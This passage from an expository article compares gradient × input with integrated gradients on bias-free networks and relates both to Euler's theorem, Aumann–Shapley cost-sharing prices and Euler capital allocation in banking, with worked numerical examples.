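| With biases | Gradient alone | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Without biases | IG | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Without biases | Gradient × input | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
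| Without biases | Gradient alone | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Without biases | Random | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

On the network without biases, gradient × input matches IG using one gradient instead of 128. The theorem guarantees this match, so the scores confirm the calculation but add no evidence that either method is good. Hesse and colleagues didn't score gradient × input on the network with biases, so this test doesn't show how much removing the biases improves its scores.

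IG scores better on the network with biases by all four measures. That could mean that removing biases makes a network harder to explain, but such scores also depend on the size of a network's logits and on its accuracy. In a later paper from the same group, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) argue that tests which delete more and more of an image aren't suitable for comparing different networks.

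Hesse and colleagues also used attributions during training. They trained small networks on medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later, with a penalty that favoured attributions concentrated on few features. They drew 200 datasets of 100 people each. Gradient × input on networks without biases gave better predictions than the other methods that need only one gradient. Expected Gradients, a relative of IG that averages over randomly chosen baselines, needed about 32 baselines to match it and did slightly better with more. In their measurements on a ResNet-50, a training step took 1.12 seconds for Expected Gradients with 32 baselines, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds for gradient × input.

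### Are networks without biases easier to explain?

Making gradient × input complete doesn't necessarily make it a better explanation. Grabska-Barwińska tested this before the 2021 paper by gradually reducing the biases of a trained VGG-16 and a trained ResNet-50 to zero while training them to reproduce their original outputs. VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 more than 99 per cent of it, even though ResNet-50 had used batch normalisation and failed when she removed its biases all at once.

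Her ResNet-50 also illustrates Euler's identity inside a network. For a photograph of a gazelle, she multiplied each neuron's activity by its gradient and added up the products in each layer. In the original network, the logit was 18.3, but many layers had negative sums. In the version without biases, every layer's sum was 20.2, exactly that network's logit. The identity holds at every layer of this version because each layer's activities are the input to the rest of the network, which is also homogeneous of degree one.

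She judged the explanations by removing pixels, from least to most important, until the network changed its classification. She then compared the amount of signal removed with the amount she could remove using the map for a different image. Without biases, the signed maps from the middle layers of ResNet-50 improved, but the maps from the top two layers, which were the best, didn't. The maps of absolute gradient × input attributions at the input didn't improve either. She concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability.

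The 2024 benchmark is more favourable to removing biases. Hesse and colleagues divide each image into 16 patches, set one patch at a time to zero and record how far the logit falls. A method's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the sums of its attributions in the patches. Before the test, they fine-tune each network on a mixture of intact images and images with one patch missing, so that images with a missing patch are within its training distribution.

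On a standard ResNet-50, IG from zero scored 0.196 and gradient × input only 0.07. Every method tested scored higher on a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and removing the biases as well raised almost all the scores further. The results for VGG-16 were similar. On the networks without biases, gradient × input and IG from zero must score the same.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their conclusions. Grabska-Barwińska's main comparison discards the signs of the attributions, whereas the patch score keeps them. Hesse and colleagues found that signs matter when only a small part of the image changes. On the standard ResNet-50, taking absolute values lowered IG's score from 0.196 to 0.111. Grabska-Barwińska also started from a network trained with batch normalisation and kept its scaling factors, while the benchmark removed the biases from a network without batch normalisation.

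Some of the improvement on the benchmark may also come from lower accuracy. Among the networks Hesse and colleagues tested, less accurate ones tended to have higher attribution scores, and removing the biases from the ResNet-50 without batch normalisation lowered its top-1 accuracy from 75.81 to 73.51 per cent. In the 2021 paper, Hesse and colleagues advise practitioners to check first whether their network can do without biases.

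## The same result in cost sharing and risk capital

Networks are homogeneous of degree one only when designed to be, but economists commonly assume the same property, which they call constant returns to scale. Under this assumption, a farm with twice the land and twice the labour grows twice the wheat. Economists also had the formula for IG decades before anyone applied it to networks. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that IG is the Aumann–Shapley method of dividing a joint cost, which goes back to a 1974 book on game theory by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. In cost sharing, F is the cost of a project, its inputs are the amounts that different participants demand, and the attributions are their shares of the bill. The baseline is always zero demand.

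### Paying each input its marginal product

The oldest version of the problem concerns wages and rents. In the late nineteenth century, several economists argued that each input to production earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. The adding-up problem is whether these payments sum to exactly the total output. Wicksteed argued in an 1894 essay that they do. According to *The product exhaustion theorem* (Lee, 2010), he gave the claim an early mathematical form without relating it to Euler's work, and A. W. Flux pointed out the connection the same year.

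The wage bill is the quantity of labour times its marginal product, which is labour's gradient × input attribution. The adding-up problem is therefore whether gradient × input is complete, and by Euler's theorem it is complete under constant returns to scale.

Suppose L units of labour and K units of capital produce LᵃKᵇ, and each unit is paid its marginal product. The marginal product of labour is a times the output divided by L, so labour receives a times the output in total. Capital likewise receives b times the output, and the two payments add up to (a + b) times the output. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, labour gets 70 per cent and capital 30 per cent. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the degree is 1.4 and the payments would total 140 per cent of the output. The Aumann–Shapley method divides both payments by 1.4, which gives labour 64 per cent and capital 36 per cent.

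Wicksteed later became dissatisfied with his proof, partly because of criticism from Edgeworth and Pareto, according to the foreword to the 1932 edition of the essay. Constant returns at every scale is a strong assumption, but the payments add up as long as the radial derivative equals the output at the scale where the firm operates. This happens where average cost is lowest, because there a 1 per cent increase in all inputs raises output by 1 per cent, and competition tends to push firms towards that size. Nothing comparable pushes a network's inputs towards the points where completeness holds, so completeness at a single input is usually an accident.

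Economists have also disagreed about what the payments mean. John Bates Clark claimed in 1899 that a natural law, if it worked without friction, would give each agent of production the wealth it creates. Fritz Machlup asked readers in 1955 to "forget or disregard" what Clark had written on the subject. *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, on the History of Economic Thought Website, quotes both. The formula LᵃKᵇ shows why Clark's reading is doubtful. Output is zero if either labour or capital is missing, so all of it depends on each input. The 70 and 30 per cent describe how output responds to small changes in each input, and they would add up to 100 per cent whether or not labour "created" 70 per cent of the product.

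### Prices that cover a joint cost

A firm that makes several products together may want prices that depend only on costs and bring in enough revenue to cover the total cost. Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed Aumann–Shapley prices for telephone bills in 1978, and Samet and Tauman (1982) report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* that Cornell University adopted them for its internal billing. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) proposed them for freight, with a price per unit of cargo at each destination.

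The prices are calculated as if the firm expanded all its products in fixed proportion from zero to the actual quantities. Each product's price is its average marginal cost over this expansion, and that price times the product's quantity is its IG attribution.

Suppose a telephone exchange handles q₁ long-distance and q₂ local calls at a cost of q₁ + 10s − s²/4, where s = q₁ + q₂ and s is at most 20. With 6 long-distance and 2 local calls, the cost is 70. The marginal costs are 7 and 6, so charging marginal cost brings in 54 and leaves a loss of 16. The Aumann–Shapley prices average the marginal costs as both quantities grow in proportion from zero to 6 and 2. These prices are 9 and 8, which bring in 70. If the cost function were homogeneous of degree one, the marginal costs would stay the same throughout this expansion, and the Aumann–Shapley prices would equal them.

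Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and Mirman and Tauman (1982), in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently derived these prices from axioms. Mirman and Tauman's axioms mention only costs and quantities, so one can accept them without any game theory. Samet and Tauman use five:

- Rescaling: switching from kilograms to tonnes multiplies the price by 1,000.
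- Consistency: products that play the same role in the cost function have the same price, as red and blue cars do if only the total number of cars matters.
- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of labour and materials, the price is the sum of the prices for each.
- Positivity: if producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- Cost sharing: the revenue equals the cost.

Consistency gives a reason to prefer IG to the Shapley–Shubik method, a choice that Sundararajan and colleagues called somewhat subjective. Suppose that making s cars costs √s, and a factory makes 3 red cars and 1 blue one. Shapley–Shubik charges about 0.46 for each red car and 0.63 for the blue one, though red and blue cars cost the same to make. Aumann–Shapley charges 0.5 for every car.

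Samet and Tauman also work out what the first four axioms allow without cost sharing. For a cost function C and quantities q, the price of product i must have the form

∫₀¹ ∂ᵢC(tq) dμ(t),

where μ assigns non-negative weights to the stages t of the expansion. Spreading a total weight of 1 evenly gives Aumann–Shapley prices, and cost sharing forces this choice. Putting all the weight at t = 1 gives marginal-cost prices. A stronger positivity axiom, which forbids negative prices even if the cost is non-decreasing only near the actual quantities, forces all the weight to t = 1, though the total weight can be any constant.

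Multiplying these two kinds of price by the quantities gives IG and gradient × input. The axioms that separate them conflict wherever a function saturates. If the cost is flat near the actual quantities, the stronger positivity axiom requires every price to be zero, while cost sharing requires the prices to cover the firm's total cost. If the cost function is homogeneous of degree one, the marginal costs don't depend on t, so every μ with total weight 1 gives the same prices.

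However, Samet and Tauman's theorems assume that the cost function is continuously differentiable everywhere, including at zero production. The only degree-one functions that meet this condition are linear, so the nonlinear ones needed separate theorems. Uniqueness on the larger class of functions doesn't guarantee it on the smaller one, because the axioms allow fewer comparisons when there are fewer functions. *Prices for Homogeneous Cost Functions* (1983) established a unique continuous price mechanism for convex, non-decreasing costs of degree one. Haimanko (2002), in *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions*, proved that standard versions of the axioms single out marginal-cost prices on homogeneous cost functions, convex or not.

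Haimanko's theorem is close to a uniqueness result for gradient × input on degree-one networks, but it requires continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks. *Cost sharing* (2001) covers cost functions with kinks separately.

### Dividing a bank's capital

A bank holds capital as a buffer against large losses. It sets the amount with a risk measure, which turns the uncertain profit of the whole portfolio into one number. Gains on some positions offset losses on others, so the portfolio usually needs less capital than its positions would need separately. The bank must divide this saving among the positions. The sizes of the positions correspond to the features, and an empty portfolio corresponds to the zero baseline.

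Suppose two assets have independent profits, each with a variance of 1 per unit. A portfolio with 3 units of the first and 4 of the second has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. A bank that measures risk by standard deviation is using a measure of degree one, because doubling every position doubles it. The partial derivatives are 3/5 and 4/5, so gradient × input gives 1.8 and 3.2, which sum to 5. Finance calls this the Euler allocation. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) gives the general formula, in which each position's share of the risk is the covariance of its profit with the portfolio's, divided by the portfolio's standard deviation.

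Gradient × input gives 18 and 32, which sum to 50, twice the variance, because the variance is homogeneous of degree two. The Aumann–Shapley allocation is half of each, 9 and 16.

*A Note on Representation of BSDE-Based Dynamic Risk Measures* (Mabitsela, Guambe and Kufakunesu, 2018) credits Michel Denault with observing in a 2001 paper that the Aumann–Shapley allocation reduces to the gradient when the risk measure is positively homogeneous. The equality between IG from zero and gradient × input was therefore known in finance sixteen years before the IG paper. One of Denault's criteria for a sound allocation is "no undercut", which means that no group of positions should be allocated more capital than it would need on its own, because its managers would then want to leave the bank.

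Tasche shows that the Euler allocation meets this condition for each individual position if the risk measure is smooth, has degree one and is sub-additive, meaning that the risk of two portfolios combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Under the same conditions, the allocation also assigns each position at least as much risk as the bank would shed by removing it.

| Position | Fall in risk if removed | Euler allocation | Risk on its own |
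|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 4 units | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Occlusion computes the first column. On network A, occlusion gave (5, 4) and gradient × input gave (3, 4), so the inequality fails for the first feature. Network A isn't sub-additive, since its output at (4, 4) exceeds the sum of its outputs at (3, 1) and (1, 3).

Banks more often use two other measures of degree one. Value at Risk is the loss that the portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond it. A position's Euler contribution to Value at Risk is its average loss in the scenarios where the portfolio's loss equals the Value at Risk. For Expected Shortfall, the average is over scenarios where the portfolio's loss is at least that large. A network's gradient takes one backward pass, but these averages can be hard to compute. Targino,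 Peters and Shevchenko (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models*, consider capital set at the 99.9 per cent level. A plain simulation would then use only one scenario in a thousand for Expected Shortfall. For Value at Risk, they need an approximation because the probability that the portfolio's loss exactly equals it is zero.

### Which positions to grow

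Tasche's main argument for the gradient is about deciding which positions to grow. Banks compare businesses by their return on capital, the expected profit divided by the capital. If a position earns a higher return on its allocated capital than the portfolio earns overall, the bank would like to conclude that growing the position slightly will raise the overall return. Tasche proves that, for a smooth risk measure, only the gradient makes this conclusion valid for all expected profits.

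To see why, let mᵢ be the expected profit per unit of position i, let f be the portfolio's risk, and let Q be its return on capital. By the quotient rule, growing position i raises Q exactly when mᵢ is greater than Q ∂ᵢf. If the bank allocates aᵢ of capital per unit, it judges the position worth growing when mᵢ is greater than Q aᵢ. When aᵢ differs from ∂ᵢf, we can choose mᵢ between the two thresholds, adjusting the other profits to keep Q fixed, and the bank will then be wrong about whether growing the position raises Q.

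The Shapley–Shubik method, known in finance as Shapley allocation, assigns risk capital of 2 to the first position and 3 to the second. If the first asset has an expected profit of 0.064 per unit and the second 0.077, the total expected profit is 0.5 and the overall return on risk capital is 10 per cent.

| Position | Expected profit | Return on Euler capital (%) | Return on Shapley capital (%) |
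|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.192 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| 4 units | 0.308 | 9.6 | 10.3 |

The two allocations imply growing different positions. Raising the first from 3 units to 3.1 lifts the overall return to 10.007 per cent, while raising the second from 4 to 4.1 lowers it to 9.993 per cent. The Euler allocation, which favours the first position, is therefore correct for small changes, but growing that position beyond about 3.32 units lowers the return.

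The argument doesn't need homogeneity, but the gradient terms of a smooth risk measure add up to the total risk only if the measure has degree one. No other smooth measure allows an allocation that both adds up and gives correct signals. Variance has degree two, so the bank has to choose between these properties. Under the Aumann–Shapley allocation of 9 and 16, which adds up, the first position returns 2.13 per cent and the portfolio returns 2 per cent. This suggests that the bank should grow the first position, but growing it to 3.1 units lowers the portfolio's return to 1.98 per cent. The gradient terms, 18 and 32, correctly put the returns of both positions below 2 per cent, but they allocate twice the capital that the bank holds.

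Tasche also reports that one critic found the method incompatible with the decentralised risk management of large institutions. One possible reason is that a position's capital can change even when its managers have done nothing. In the example, if the first position grows from 3 units to 4, the capital of the second falls from 3.2 to 2.83. Two other critics concluded that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all.

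### Risk measures without degree one

A bank can sometimes restore homogeneity by redefining the problem. Tasche considers pools of loans whose losses investors take in layers. The first layer absorbs the pool's loss L up to a threshold c, so it loses min(L, c) = L − ReLU(L − c). A fixed threshold acts like a bias. If two loans are certain to lose 3 and 4 and c is fixed at 5, the layer loses 5, but small changes in the loans don't affect that loss, so gradient × input assigns zero to both. Tasche instead lets the threshold grow in proportion to the pool, for example as a multiple of its expected loss. The layer's expected loss is then homogeneous of degree one, and Euler's theorem divides it among the loans, giving shares of 2.14 and 2.86 in the example. Scaling a network's biases along with its input restores homogeneity in the same way.

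Convex risk measures are not required to be homogeneous of degree one, because doubling a very large position may more than double its risk. Mabitsela and colleagues note that the Aumann–Shapley allocation still adds up to the total risk for such measures, whereas the gradient allocation doesn't in general. They apply their results to the entropic risk measure, (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)], where X is the portfolio's profit, E is the expected value and γ sets the aversion to risk. If profits are normally distributed with mean zero and γ = 2, this measure equals the variance. Our portfolio then again has a risk of 25, which Aumann–Shapley divides into 9 and 16.

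Recent work on bank regulation treats the Euler allocation as the degree-one case of Aumann–Shapley. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, compare the main methods on simple and realistic portfolios under two sets of rules for trading risk, Basel 2.5 and the newer Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. They judge Shapley allocation the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and computing time. It requires only the risk of each combination of business units, without homogeneity or derivatives. The exact formula for 20 units has about ten million terms, but if combinations are sampled at random, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of units.

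Tasche's argument still applies despite their preference, since Shapley allocation gave the wrong signal in the example above. Scaringi and Bianchetti also propose replacing negative allocations with zero and shrinking the others to preserve the total. In an Euler allocation, a negative number would mean that growing the position reduces the bank's risk, and a zero would hide this.

### From positions to features

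The mathematics carries over to networks unchanged, because Euler's theorem and the pricing axioms concern only functions and their arguments. But Tasche writes that his case for the gradient relies heavily on the portfolio's profit being linear in its positions, and on the homogeneity of the risk measure. His case also compares each position's risk with its expected profit, which a pixel doesn't have. The derivative still has its local meaning for a network. On network A at (3, 1), raising the first feature by 1 per cent raises the output by 0.03, which is 1 per cent of that feature's attribution. Gradient × input has this meaning wherever the network is differentiable, whatever its degree of homogeneity.

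Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a fireboat usually doesn't plan to brighten particular pixels. The argument from decisions is more relevant when people control the features, such as the doses of several drugs or the amounts spent on different advertisements. Even then, a user who wants to know the effect of a small change needs the gradient but not completeness.

The zero baseline and the path from it are also easier to defend in economics than in machine learning. A bank can hold half its portfolio, and a factory can run at half its output, but half of a word's embedding needn't correspond to any word. An asset that the bank doesn't hold adds nothing to its risk, so it should be allocated no capital. A blackbird's black pixels also have the value zero, but they can help a network identify the bird.
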